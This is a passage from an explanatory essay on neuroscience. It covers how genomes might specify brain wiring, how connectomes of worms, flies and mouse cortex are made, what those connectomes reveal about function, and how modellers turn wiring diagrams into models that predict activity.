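Kerstjens and Zador write that Lazebnik's radio and the 6502 study were discouraging, but that the design of the brain "may be recoverable" by asking how a genome must specify it. Limits on storage and time push their imaginary computer scientist towards solutions like those of real embryos, with the gigabyte of storage constraining the design as the wood does in Dennett's bridge. They take this to suggest that embryos develop as they do partly out of computational necessity.

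The argument is good, but the resemblance is weaker evidence because the computer scientist is hypothetical. Kerstjens and Zador already knew how axons find their way, which made it much easier to arrive at the same answer. Someone could run a fairer test by giving the problem to engineers who have never studied biological development.

Even a perfect growth program would not explain what the finished circuit computes. For example, a rule for building an adder could be to make 32 copies of a given cell in a row and join each cell's carry output to the carry input of the next. This rule is far shorter than the netlist, and it would show an analyst that all the columns are the same, so understanding one is enough, and that the number 32 is incidental. It might help as much as the shorter descriptions that Efe and colleagues gave to Haiku. But the rule does not specify that the cell adds. If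 the cell had the same inputs and outputs but different gates inside, the same rule would build a different machine. Likewise, a rule that keeps neighbouring points in the eye next to each other in the brain shows that the arrangement matters, but does not explain what the receiving neurons do with the signals. A similar rule could connect the skin to the brain.

Researchers may not even be able to tell from the program what it will build. In Brain Inspired's *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger*, the neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger calls the process "algorithmic growth" and argues that it takes little information to start, but that nobody can predict the result without letting the network grow. John Conway's Game of Life illustrates the difficulty. On a grid of squares, a live square survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead one comes to life if it has exactly three. With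 only these rules, some starting patterns produce moving shapes forever, and people have built working computers from others. No general method can predict the fate of every pattern. Brains may be more predictable, since an embryo would not be very viable if small changes greatly altered the outcome, but a researcher would probably still have to run the program to learn what it makes.

The genetic program also doesn't include what an animal learns later. Dennett notes that Chinese speech affects the brains of people who know Chinese differently from the brains of people who don't, and no genome contains that difference. Chance also plays a part. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* lists developmental noise, random variation in gene activity, and environmental influences as sources of differences that nobody could predict from the genome alone.

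A growth program could still help neuroscientists decide which features of a brain are worth explaining. Suppose an anatomist finds a synapse between two particular neurons in one mouse and wants to know what it is for. If the growth rules specify only that cells of one type connect to nearby cells of another, the pairing of those two neurons may be an accident of development or a result of learning, and genetically identical mice will often lack that synapse. The connection between the two types is the part that selection could have shaped, so Dennett's question about reasons might have an answer there.

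## What does a complete wiring diagram reveal about function?

A connectome is a map of every neuron in all or part of a nervous system and the synapses between them. It is the closest thing neuroscientists have to a chip's netlist, and they can map it without knowing the rules by which the brain grew. Anatomists know much less about neurons than hardware analysts know about gates, so what they can infer from a connectome depends heavily on what else they know about its neurons.

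### How anatomists make a connectome

In 1979 Francis Crick wrote that it was no use asking for "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue" together with the firing of all its neurons. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) presents what it calls a first draft of that experiment. The data come from the MICrONS programme and cover about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex.

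Researchers at Baylor College of Medicine first used a protein that glows when a neuron is active to record about 75,900 neurons in the living mouse while it watched film clips. They then shipped the mouse to the Allen Institute, where researchers chemically preserved the brain's structure, removed the recorded tissue and used a machine to cut it into nearly 28,000 slices, each 40 nanometres thick. People watched the machine around the clock for 12 days because losing several slices in a row would have left a gap too wide to trace a thin axon across. Five electron microscopes then took about six months to photograph the slices.

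At Princeton, software aligned the pictures and traced the cells. One neural network estimated whether neighbouring points belonged to the same cell, and a further step joined the likely matches into larger pieces. The software also marked the synapses and identified the cell on each side. The team checked the software's detections against 8,611 synapses marked by hand, and estimated that 96 per cent of the detections were real and that the software had found 89 per cent of the real synapses. The software made 524 million detections, so these rates imply about 20 million false synapses and some 60 million missed ones.

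Tracing errors can do more damage. If the software breaks an axon in two, the neuron loses every connection beyond the break. If it joins two cells together, each appears to have the other's connections as well. Proofreaders must make between 100 and 1,000 corrections per axon, and one working full-time can make about 500 a week. At that rate, one person would need between 320 and 3,200 years to finish the axons of all 84,035 neurons that the team has separated from one another. By September 2024 the project had made more than a million corrections and proofread the axons of 1,433 neurons, some more fully than others. Dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive most of their synapses, needed far less work.

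The team that mapped the male fruit fly used a different method, in which an ion beam shaves thin layers off the tissue between images. According to Berg and colleagues' 2025 preprint, seven microscopes ran for 13 months, and proofreading took about 44 person-years. Even so, only 40 per cent of the synaptic connections have a proofread neuron at both ends, mostly because the finest branches that receive signals are hard to trace. If synapses are lost at random, a connection of 100 synapses still shows up as about 40, but a connection of two synapses disappears more than a third of the time. The strong connections in the map are therefore much more reliable than the absence of weak ones.

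Anatomists then sort the neurons into types by their shapes and connections, much as Jonas and Kording's algorithm sorted the transistors of the 6502. Fly researchers can also look for the same types in other flies, a check missing from the 6502 study. Berg and colleagues found a match in an earlier map for 97.5 per cent of the male's neurons. Researchers also use software to predict which neurotransmitter a neuron releases, training it on images of synapses from neurons whose transmitter they already know.

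### The main maps

John White and colleagues published the first complete connectome in 1986, in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, after about a decade of work. *Connectomes*, a review by Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), describes researchers tracing neurons on printed images with felt-tip pens. Later teams revised the worm's map and added one for the male. Nearly 40 years passed before anyone finished a connectome of another adult animal's brain, that of a female fruit fly, which the FlyWire project published in October 2024. Berg, Beckett and colleagues followed with the male fly's whole central nervous system in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (*Cell*, September 2026).

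| Tissue | Published | Neurons | Synapses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole worm (*C. elegans*) | 1986 | 302 | about 7,000 chemical, 600 electrical |
| Female fly's brain | 2024 | 139,255 | more than 50 million |
| Cubic millimetre of mouse cortex | 2025 | 84,035 traced separately | 524 million |
| Male fly's brain and nerve cord | 2026 | 166,700 | 312 million |

The two fly totals follow different counting rules, so they do not mean that males have six times as many synapses. In a fly, one release site usually faces several receiving neurons, and the male's 312 million receiving sites share 46 million release sites.

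Kyllmann and Keesey list new wiring diagrams of nematodes and the larval zebrafish. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2025) maps a female fly's brain together with its nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord. Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* describes the result as proof that local modules, rather than a central commander, control walking and flying. The wiring can show that such modules exist and have the connections they would need, but finding out how much they do by themselves requires experiments on moving flies.

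### The worm's touch circuit

*C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, backs away from a light touch near its head and moves forward after a touch near its tail. Chalfie, Sulston and colleagues (1985) worked out the circuit behind these responses in *The neural circuit for touch sensitivity in Caenorhabditis elegans*. They used electron micrographs to trace the connections from six touch receptor neurons, through five pairs of interneurons, to 69 motor neurons. Then they killed the precursors of chosen cells with a laser and watched how the worms behaved.

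The diagram made the lesions practical by narrowing the candidates to five types of interneuron. When either of two cells can do a job, killing one may change nothing, so an experimenter has to kill both. A worm with 302 neurons has 45,451 possible pairs of cells to test, but five types of interneuron form only ten pairs.

| Place touched | Receptor neurons | Interneurons | Movement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
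| Front | two ALMs and one AVM | AVD and AVB | backward |
| Rear | two PLMs | PVC | forward |

Nobody could have derived this table from the wiring alone. The front receptors connect to AVD through electrical synapses and to PVC through chemical ones. The rear receptors have electrical synapses with PVC and chemical synapses with AVD. Someone who saw only the connections might conclude that a touch anywhere starts both movements. The micrographs could not show whether a synapse was inhibitory, but the usual explanation is that these chemical synapses are, so a touch at the front starts a retreat and suppresses forward movement.

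Worms without the sixth receptor, PVM, still escape, and PVM cannot trigger an escape by itself, according to the review *Mechanosensory molecules and circuits in C. elegans*. Without the lesions, an anatomist and a physiologist would both have put PVM in the escape circuit, because it resembles the other five receptors and responds to gentle touch towards the rear.

Later evidence supports these roles. *Interlocked transcription factor feedback loops maintain and restore touch sensation* (2025) cites studies in which researchers killed PVC, stimulated neurons with light and recorded their activity. These studies confirmed that the worm needs PVC to respond to a touch at the rear. But Chalfie and colleagues had an unusually easy problem, because they were studying a reflex with an obvious stimulus and response in an animal whose neurons are so consistent that researchers can find PVC in every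 worm.

### Predictions from the fly's wiring

In flies, researchers have gone further and predicted what some neurons do before recording from them. Kyllmann and Keesey describe Dm3 neurons, which are in the part of the brain that processes vision. Anatomists had recognized two kinds of Dm3, and the connectome revealed a third. A fly's eye is a hexagonal grid, which has three main axes, and each kind of Dm3 runs along a different one. Their connections with three other cell types suggested a circuit for detecting edges and shapes, and recordings from living flies later supported the prediction.

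Another prediction was that a circuit connecting LC10a and LC10c, two types of neuron that carry information about small objects such as other flies, would behave like a toggle switch. A cell type called TuTuA1 receives input from LC10a and inhibits LC10c, while TuTuA2 receives input from LC10c and inhibits LC10a. If LC10a becomes slightly more active, TuTuA1 suppresses LC10c. TuTuA2 then gets less input, so it inhibits LC10a less, and LC10a becomes more active still. The wiring also linked the circuit to neurons involved in aggression. Experimenters who triggered aggression by stimulating neurons with light found that the behaviour depended on the switch.

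Besides the wiring, these predictions relied on knowing what LC10 neurons respond to and on inferring from the predicted transmitter that the TuTuA cells inhibit their targets. The examples are also successes picked from a large literature, so they do not show how often such predictions fail.

Comparing the sexes is another way to infer function from wiring, because male and female flies behave differently in known ways. The abstract of the *Cell* paper lists 8,069 neuron types that look the same in both sexes, 138 that differ in form, 289 found only in males and 71 found only in females. About 6 per cent of these types differ between the sexes or occur in only one. Most of the differences are in higher brain centres, while the neurons close to the senses and muscles are nearly the same.

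The response to courtship song shows how a few different connections could change behaviour. Both sexes have neurons called vpoEN that respond to the song. In females, they excite a neuron that opens the plate covering the genitals, which allows the male to mate. Males lack this neuron, and their vpoEN cells connect instead to some of the P1 neurons, which promote courtship and aggression. Berg and colleagues call this a changeover switch because the same sensory signal goes to different places in the two sexes.

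The map also suggested why vPN1, a male neuron type activated by song, had seemed to excite P1 even though the images indicate that it releases an inhibitory transmitter. Berg and colleagues found that vPN1 inhibits another type, mAL, which in turn inhibits P1. Activity in vPN1 would therefore release P1 from inhibition.

With so few brains mapped, it is hard to tell sex differences from individual ones. The male has more sensory neurons than the female in four groups that detect pheromones or similar smells, which makes sense for courtship, but Berg and colleagues point out that two brains are too few for statistics. They also found that connection strengths generally differed between the male and the FlyWire female in a brain region that handles smell. But a partial map of another female resembled the male, so the FlyWire brain was the unusual one, probably because of how it was imaged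 and traced. If they had compared only the two brains, they could have mistaken this for a sex difference.

Different wiring can produce similar behaviour, a property called degeneracy. *Sexually dimorphic architecture and function of a mechanosensory circuit in C. elegans* describes an example in a worm whose nervous system is small enough to map completely. Males and hermaphrodites respond similarly to a harsh touch on the tail, although they use different neurons and connections.

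### Which neurons connect in the mouse's cortex?

A cell type in the fly brain often consists of a few neurons that do much the same thing in every fly, so researchers can usually apply one fly's wiring map to another. In the mouse cortex, a single type includes very many neurons, which respond to different things. Bae and colleagues give this as their reason for recording neural activity and mapping the wiring in the same animal.

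Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used the MICrONS data to test whether neurons with similar responses tend to connect. The mouse had seen only six clips repeatedly, too few for a precise comparison, so the team trained an artificial neural network, or "digital twin", to predict each neuron's response to a video. They showed the twin 250 new clips and measured how closely the predicted responses of each pair of neurons matched. In tests on other mice, this measure was more accurate than one based on six repeated clips.

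They also had to allow for distance, because nearby neurons often respond alike and an axon can connect only with cells it reaches. Similar neurons might therefore be connected just because they are close together. For each of 148 neurons with proofread axons, the team compared three groups: cells that received a synapse from it, cells whose dendrites came within 5 micrometres of its axon but received none, and cells in the same region that the axon never came near. Axons seldom form synapses with the dendrites they pass closely. Within the primary visual cortex, they formed only about one synapse per millimetre of dendrite within that range.

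On average, a neuron was most similar to the cells it formed synapses onto and least similar to the cells its axon never approached. This "like-to-like" tendency held within the primary visual cortex, within higher visual areas, and in both directions between them. The team then examined separately the visual pattern a neuron responds to and the place in the mouse's view where it responds. Axons tended to run near cells that were similar to the sending neuron in both respects. Among the cells within an axon's reach, those that preferred similar patterns were more likely to receive a synapse, but responding to the same part of the view generally had no such effect.

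The rule describes averages and predicts individual synapses poorly. Synapses between similar neurons were slightly larger, but the correlation was 0.032, so similarity accounts for only about 0.1 per cent of the variation in size. All the neurons came from one mouse.

The rule's function is harder to determine. Connections between similar neurons might strengthen a weak signal or fill in a missing part of a pattern. They could also be left over from learning, if neurons that are active together strengthen their connections. Or neurons may respond alike because they are connected. Ding and colleagues trained an artificial network of 1,000 units to classify images. Training produced more like-to-like connections, and deleting these harmed the network's performance more than deleting random connections of the same strength. This makes it plausible that the mouse's like-to-like connections do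 something useful, but nobody removed them from the mouse to test this, and the network result does not show what they do.

### What the images leave out

Anatomists usually estimate the strength of a connection from the number or size of its synapses, but Kyllmann and Keesey warn that synapse counts do not translate directly into functional strength. Even when anatomists predict the transmitter correctly, they may not know whether the connection excites or inhibits the receiving cell, because the effect depends on that cell's receptors. Glutamate, for example, usually excites neurons in the mouse cortex but often inhibits them in the fly brain.

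Some analyses ignore whether a connection is excitatory or inhibitory. Berg and colleagues looked for routes from the fly's senses to its muscles by treating connections as pipes of limited capacity and calculating how much could flow through them. They found bottlenecks in the neck, where relatively few neurons link the brain to the nerve cord. But because the method treats all connections alike, a strong route from a sense to a leg could either move the leg or stop it.

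Electrical synapses, or gap junctions, let current pass directly from one neuron to another. They are small, and the large maps mostly omit them. In *Lateral Facilitation between Primary Mechanosensory Neurons Controls Nose Touch Perception*, Chatzigeorgiou and Schafer (2011) showed that certain neurons in the worm's head respond to harsh touch on their own, but respond to gentle nose touch only with input from other touch neurons through gap junctions. This lets the circuit detect touches that several neurons sense together. A map of only chemical synapses would leave out the connections that make this possible.

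The images also do not show which ion channels are in a neuron's membrane. These proteins control the flow of charged particles and help determine whether a neuron responds to a given input with a steady series of spikes, a short burst or nothing. Efe and colleagues created a similar problem when they hid the functions of a circuit's gates but left its wiring intact.

Other signals do not need a synapse. Neurons release monoamines, such as dopamine and serotonin, and small proteins called neuropeptides, which can drift to cells some distance away. Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016), in *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, mapped many of these possible links in the worm by finding which neurons make each chemical and which have a receptor for it. Most of this signalling takes place outside the synaptic connectome. The monoamine network is star-shaped, with a few neurons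 broadcasting to many others. These links are only possible ones, because a cell with the right receptor may be too far away for the chemical to reach it.

A connectome shows one animal at one moment. The worm's touch circuit gains its AVB pathway as the animal matures, so a map of a young larva would lack it. Kyllmann and Keesey note that even the worm has only a handful of maps, too few to establish how wiring varies with age, experience and genes.

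### One diagram, several circuits

Many of these gaps are practical problems that better methods might solve. In a 2013 essay, *From the connectome to brain function*, Cornelia Bargmann, who studies worms, and Eve Marder, who studies crabs and lobsters, raised a deeper objection. They argued that a single wiring diagram contains several possible circuits, and that neuromodulators help determine which one is operating at a given time. Even a complete and accurate diagram would therefore not show which circuit is operating.

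Marder's evidence comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a group of about 30 neurons that controls movements of a crustacean's stomach. She found that neuromodulators directly change the ganglion's activity. Some of its neurons can leave one rhythm and join another while their anatomical connections stay the same. *Women in Neuroscience* recounts that many researchers had expected a hard-wired circuit to produce one predictable pattern.

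Circuit B in the table of invented neurons at the start shows how this can happen. With an input of 10 spikes a second, its output fires at 60 because the middle neuron inhibits it. Without changing the wiring diagram, a neuromodulator could raise the output to 80 by silencing the middle neuron, or stop the output by making the middle neuron four times as responsive.

Engineers are familiar with a version of this problem, because the 6502 chip's netlist did not contain the games it ran. But the 6502's designers kept its program separate from its wiring, whereas neuromodulators change how the brain's components behave.

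Connectomes are still useful despite this argument, and Bargmann and Marder did not claim otherwise. The wiring limits what a circuit can do, because a neuromodulator can strengthen or weaken only synapses that exist. Researchers can also map part of the missing chemistry. In *Neuromodulatory connectivity defines the structure of a behavioral neural network*, Diao, Elliott and colleagues (2017) studied the movements a developing fly makes as it sheds its old outer layer, a sequence controlled by a series of chemical signals. The team identified the neurons that respond to each signal, tested what they do, and found that these neurons form the layers of a hierarchy. Such a map can show which states are possible, but researchers still have to measure which one the animal is in.

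### What MICrONS was meant to find

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, launched MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) in 2016 to reverse engineer the algorithms of the cortex and use them to improve machine learning.

The programme gave neuroscientists the map, the recordings, the like-to-like rule and the digital twin, which also appears in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. Bae and colleagues credit tools from the programme with helping to complete the female fly's connectome. However, the programme's main 2025 papers do not present an algorithm taken from the cortex that made a machine learn better.

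Most of the help went from engineering to neuroscience. Researchers used machine learning to align the images, trace the cells, find the synapses and predict the neurons' responses. Ding and colleagues' artificial network also developed like-to-like connections through ordinary training. If existing networks already acquire this feature, engineers may have little to gain from adding it.

Researchers still hope connectomes will help engineers. In Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, Carlos Ribeiro, whose group worked on the male fly, suggests that the architecture of its nervous system could offer principles for more efficient artificial systems. That is reasonable, because a fly does a lot with few neurons and little energy. Using a connectome to find a better way for machines to learn is harder, because a learning algorithm is a rule for changing connections, and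 MICrONS mapped connections in one adult mouse at a single point in time. Several different learning rules could have produced the same like-to-like pattern.

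## Can a wiring diagram be turned into a model that predicts activity?

To predict a brain's activity from its connectome, a modeller has to turn a list of connections into equations. The equations include quantities that the images used to map the connectome do not show, so the modeller must measure these separately, guess them, or infer them from other facts about the circuit.

### What the connectome leaves blank

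A fairly simple equation for the voltage *V*ᵢ of a neuron *i* is

*τ*ᵢ d*V*ᵢ/d*t* = −*V*ᵢ + *R*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ + Σⱼ *α*ᵢⱼ *σ*ᵢⱼ *N*ᵢⱼ *f*(*V*ⱼ).

Without any input, the neuron's voltage drifts towards a resting level, *R*ᵢ. Outside input, *e*ᵢ, such as light falling on the eye, pushes the voltage away from that level, as do the other neurons that connect to this one. The sum adds up the effects of those neurons.

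| Term | Meaning | Does the connectome supply it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *N*ᵢⱼ | number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i* | yes |
| *σ*ᵢⱼ | +1 if the connection excites, −1 if it inhibits | partly, through the predicted transmitter |
| *α*ᵢⱼ | effect of a single synapse | no |
| *τ*ᵢ | how slowly the neuron responds | no |
| *R*ᵢ | resting level | no |
| *f* | how a neuron's voltage determines its output | no |

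Small differences in the missing terms can greatly change the predicted activity. Suppose a neuron excites itself through 10 synapses, each of strength *α*, and receives an input *e*. Its output equals its voltage, and its resting level is zero. Its voltage settles where *V* = 10*αV* + *e*, which gives *V* = *e*/(1 − 10*α*). The loop doubles the input if *α* is 0.05 and multiplies it by ten if *α* is 0.09. If *α* is 0.11, the voltage never settles and keeps growing. The wiring diagram is the same in all three cases. A group of neurons that excite one another can behave the same way.

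Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, write that realistic models of spiking networks are "necessarily underconstrained" even with the best available connectivity data. They use basic facts about brain activity to narrow the range of possible settings. For example, activity in real brains does not normally run away as it does in the loop with *α* at 0.11, so a modeller can reject settings that cause this. Many settings that produce plausible activity still remain.

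### Twenty million versions of one circuit

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) measured how many settings could remain possible in a very small circuit. They studied the pyloric rhythm of the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion, the cluster of neurons in which Marder had studied neuromodulation. Three kinds of neuron fire repeated bursts in the order PD, LP, PY. All the chemical synapses between them are inhibitory. Each burst from a pacemaker group that includes the PD neurons silences the LP and PY neurons. When the inhibition ends, they rebound and fire, LP before PY.

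The team reduced the circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, all with realistic but different ion channels, which gave 150 combinations. Four of the synapses could have any of five strengths, from zero to 100 nanosiemens (a unit of electrical conductance), and the three synapses onto PY had a sixth option. This gave 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 sets of synapse strengths. The team simulated all 20,250,000 combinations of neurons and synapse strengths.

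About 4 million of these circuits, or 20 per cent, produced bursts in the right order. The team then compared them with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 features such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. Of all the circuits, 452,516, or 2.2 per cent, fell within the lobsters' range on every feature. These successful circuits included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 per cent of the successful circuits, and it is also weak in real animals.

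The ambiguity remained under a stricter standard. Prinz and colleagues chose one circuit with a medium-speed rhythm, looked for others within 10 per cent of it on all 15 features, and found a group of 633. Most synapse strengths in that group still covered the full range. Circuits with identical synapse strengths also produced very different rhythms if their neurons had different ion channels, so even a connectome that gave the exact strength of every synapse would not have been enough to predict the rhythm. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, a later study of a similar model, reports in its title that the neurons' own channels matter more to the rhythm than the synapses do. This is a problem for connectomics, because the images show synapses but not channels.

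A simulation can show that very different circuits would work, but not that lobsters have them. *Models Wagging the Dog* (Nowotny and Rabinovich) questions whether a database of simulations can settle how much real circuits vary. Experiments now provide some direct evidence. *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports two- to sixfold variation between animals in many of the parameters that matter. That is substantial, but much less than the range that worked in the simulations. In a real lobster, one synapse probably cannot change a hundredfold unless something else changes to compensate.

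The variation also affects how the circuits respond to extreme conditions. Marder's group exposed crabs' pyloric circuits to changes in temperature, acidity and potassium. All the animals coped well with large changes, but extreme changes made the rhythm crash, revealing differences between animals that had been invisible under normal conditions.

Whether different circuits count as doing the same thing, which is called degeneracy, depends on how closely their results have to match, so a claim of degeneracy needs to specify the tolerance. *ApproxBrain* (2026) describes a search for the smallest set of neurons that could still perform a task in a connectome-based model. The search found only one smallest circuit with an error limit of 0.05, but at least three different ones with a limit of 0.10, each with 148 or 149 neurons. In one of the alternatives, a neuron from outside the original circuit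 largely made up for the loss of a neuron that the original circuit needed.

A modeller can also keep all the parameter settings that fit the data instead of choosing one. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* uses a neural network to estimate the full range of these settings for 31 parameters of the crab's circuit. Predictions that hold across that range are safer than predictions from a single best fit.

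### Giving every neuron the same properties

For the whole fly brain, the boldest solution was to ignore the differences between neurons. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a model of 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire connectome and gave every neuron identical properties. Each one is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, which means that its voltage leaks back towards rest, and that it fires and resets whenever the voltage reaches a threshold. With voltages in millivolts and times in milliseconds, the equations are

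d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* + 52))/20 and d*g*/d*t* = −*g*/5.

The resting level is −52 and the threshold is −45. When a spike arrives from a neuron with *N* synapses onto this one, *g* rises by 0.275 × *N*, or falls by that amount if the connection is inhibitory. Solving the equations shows that a single spike can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through at least about 160 synapses. Weaker connections can also make it fire if their spikes arrive together or in quick succession.

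The team took most of the parameter values from earlier work on flies. The only free parameter was the 0.275, which Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, describes as fitted by trial and error. The model has no activity until someone activates some of its neurons, so the team could activate a set of sensory neurons and see where the activity spread.

The team first tested the model on taste. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the tube's largest segment. Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second made MN9 fire in every simulation. After the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations. The result therefore depended on how strong and weak connections are arranged in the fly's brain, and not just on their overall mix.

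The model also predicted the effects of interventions. The team compared it with real flies in which they had activated one cell type at a time with light, for 106 cell types in the brain's feeding region:

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted none | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent, but answering "no" every time would have been right for 92 of them. The more impressive result is that 10 of the model's 11 positive predictions were correct. Shiu and colleagues report an accuracy of 91 per cent across all 164 predictions they could test, and 84 per cent when this screen is excluded.

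Some of the correct predictions were surprising. The model predicted that taste neurons known as Ir94e would suppress extension of the proboscis, although researchers had thought these neurons attracted flies to slightly salty food. It also predicted that this suppression could not override a strong taste of sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions. In the circuit for grooming the antennae, two groups of sensory neurons connect directly to a neuron called aBN1, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate aBN1 strongly, and recordings confirmed this, although the wiring diagram alone would lead one to expect both groups to activate it. Based on the model, three inhibitory neurons are the likely reason, but nobody has tested them yet.

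One of the model's failures probably comes from its assumption that every neuron is silent at rest. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but the model does not predict this. Phantom inhibits a neuron called Scapula, which inhibits a neuron that helps to drive MN9. In a living fly, Scapula is probably active already, so Phantom can release MN9 by silencing Scapula. In the model, Scapula is already silent, so inhibiting it has no effect. The model would fail in the same way with vPN1, the song neuron that seems to excite courtship cells by inhibiting their inhibitors.

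Another cell type, Usnea, is necessary for feeding in real flies but not in the model. The team suspected that Usnea signals with neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. When they blocked a gene needed to make neuropeptides only in Usnea, feeding suffered much as it did when they silenced the cells entirely. Shiu and colleagues expect the model to do badly wherever neuromodulation or constant background inhibition is important, and they do not trust its exact firing rates. The model is most useful for choosing which neurons to test.

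### Training the missing numbers on a task

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) let the neurons differ and inferred the missing numbers from the task the circuit performs. They modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, using the equation at the start of this section. The synapse counts came from the connectome, and most of the signs came from data on gene activity. They then trained the remaining numbers, as engineers train an artificial neural network, until the model could estimate the motion in clips from an animated film.

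The model has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. A network of that size with unrestricted wiring would have about 2.2 billion unknowns. The fly's visual system repeats the same small circuit for each point in the field of view, so the team assumed that all neurons of one type share the same properties. That left 734 unknowns: 65 resting levels, 65 response times and 604 synapse strengths.

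A separate decoding network estimated motion from the model's activity. A powerful enough decoder might have detected the motion by itself and spoiled the experiment, so the team gave it the activity from only one instant at a time. Detecting motion requires comparing the present with the past, so the model of the fly had to make that comparison.

The team trained 50 versions of the model from the same wiring, without using recordings of neural activity, and compared the best ten with the results of 26 earlier studies. The median prediction of the ten correctly indicated whether a cell prefers light or dark for all 32 cell types in which experiments had established the preference. The models also identified the T4 and T5 neurons as direction-selective, meaning that these cells respond more to motion in one direction than another. They got some details wrong, such as predicting that a brief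 flash would raise the voltage of a cell type called Tm4, when it actually lowers it.

The model needed both the detailed wiring and training on the task to predict activity well, as the team found by removing each in turn. With the full wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, it still predicted preferences for light or dark but did poorly on the direction of motion. It predicted activity poorly in general when it was trained with only a rough diagram of which cell types connect to which.

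Even with both, the answer was not unique. A type of neuron called T4c prefers upward motion in real flies. It did so in some of the 50 models, but it preferred downward motion in others and had no preference in the rest. The average task errors of these three groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the correct group beat the group with the opposite preference by less than half a per cent. In that second group, the neurons Mi4 and Mi9, which inhibit T4c from either side, also had their preferences for light and dark swapped. Recording from T4c alone would therefore be enough to choose the right models for all three cell types.

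Earlier research contributed to this success. Lappalainen and colleagues chose motion detection as the task because decades of experiments had shown that the circuit performs it, and they chose this circuit because they could check the model's predictions. If nobody knew what a part of the brain does, a modeller would have to guess the task, and a wrong guess might produce a well-trained model of something the brain does not do.

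The method may also depend on sparse wiring. The team tested this on artificial networks that recognize handwritten digits, whose connections and responses were fully known. They copied each network's connections, but not their strengths, and trained the copy on the same task. The median correlation between the responses of matching neurons was 0.85 when the original had 10 per cent of all possible connections, and 0.38 when it had 80 per cent. Adding rough estimates of connection strength raised the correlation above 0.9 at every level of sparsity. Real nervous systems are sparse, which is encouraging, but most are far less regular than a fly's eye.

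### Recording a few neurons to settle the rest

A modeller who does not know a circuit's task can use recordings instead. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, developed a theory of how many neurons the recordings need to cover. They used one artificial network to stand in for the brain. A second network, with the same connection strengths but different properties in its individual neurons, learns to reproduce the first network's activity. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* summarises their finding that the wiring alone often permits many patterns of activity, but recordings from a small subset of neurons can identify the right one.

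It may seem odd that recording one neuron could reveal the properties of another. An invented circuit shows how it can. Neurons X and Y both connect to a third neuron, Z, which simply adds up its inputs. X makes three synapses on Z, and Y makes one. After a brief stimulus, X and Y both start at the same level and fade away, one quickly and one slowly, so the activity of Z is

*Z*(*t*) = 3e^(−*t*/*τ*_X) + e^(−*t*/*τ*_Y).

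An experimenter who records only Z sees a large component and a small one, which fade at different speeds. The connectome shows that the large one must come from X, so this single recording gives the response times of both X and Y. If X and Y made two synapses each, the recording would still reveal the two speeds, but a recording from X would be needed to show which neuron was slower. The choice of which neurons to record can therefore matter as much as how many are recorded.

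This approach also leaves relatively few unknowns. A network of *n* neurons can have up to *n*² connections, but if each neuron has only two unknown properties, there are just 2*n* unknowns. For 1,000 neurons, the connectome would supply up to a million numbers and leave 2,000 to be estimated. However, the theory assumes that the connection strengths and the type of equation are correct. A real connectome gives only synapse counts, and the equations used with it may leave out an important process such as neuromodulation. More recordings will not necessarily correct these problems.

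### The proposed compiler

Konrad Kording, who had tested neuroscience's methods on the 6502, has proposed getting the missing numbers from better images. In *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) describe an "ultrastructure-to-dynamics compiler", which nobody has built yet. Ultrastructure is the fine structure of cells, down to the parts of a single synapse. The compiler would translate images of brain tissue into parameters that a simulator can use, much as a software compiler translates a program into instructions that a machine can run.

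The model's input would be a map of wiring and cell shapes, with labels showing where particular molecules are, plus information about the conditions under which researchers obtained the tissue. Ordinary electron microscope images may not distinguish a working synapse from a silent one, but labels for the receptors could rule out some possibilities.

The output would be a range of likely values for each parameter. For example, the compiler might estimate a 90 per cent chance that a spike at a certain synapse raises the receiving cell's voltage by between 0.3 and 0.6 millivolts. The proposal requires these ranges to be calibrated, meaning that over many such estimates, 90 per cent of the ranges should contain the true value. The parameters would only have to summarize the combined effect of the molecular details well enough to predict what the synapse or cell does, so they would not have to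 match individual molecules.

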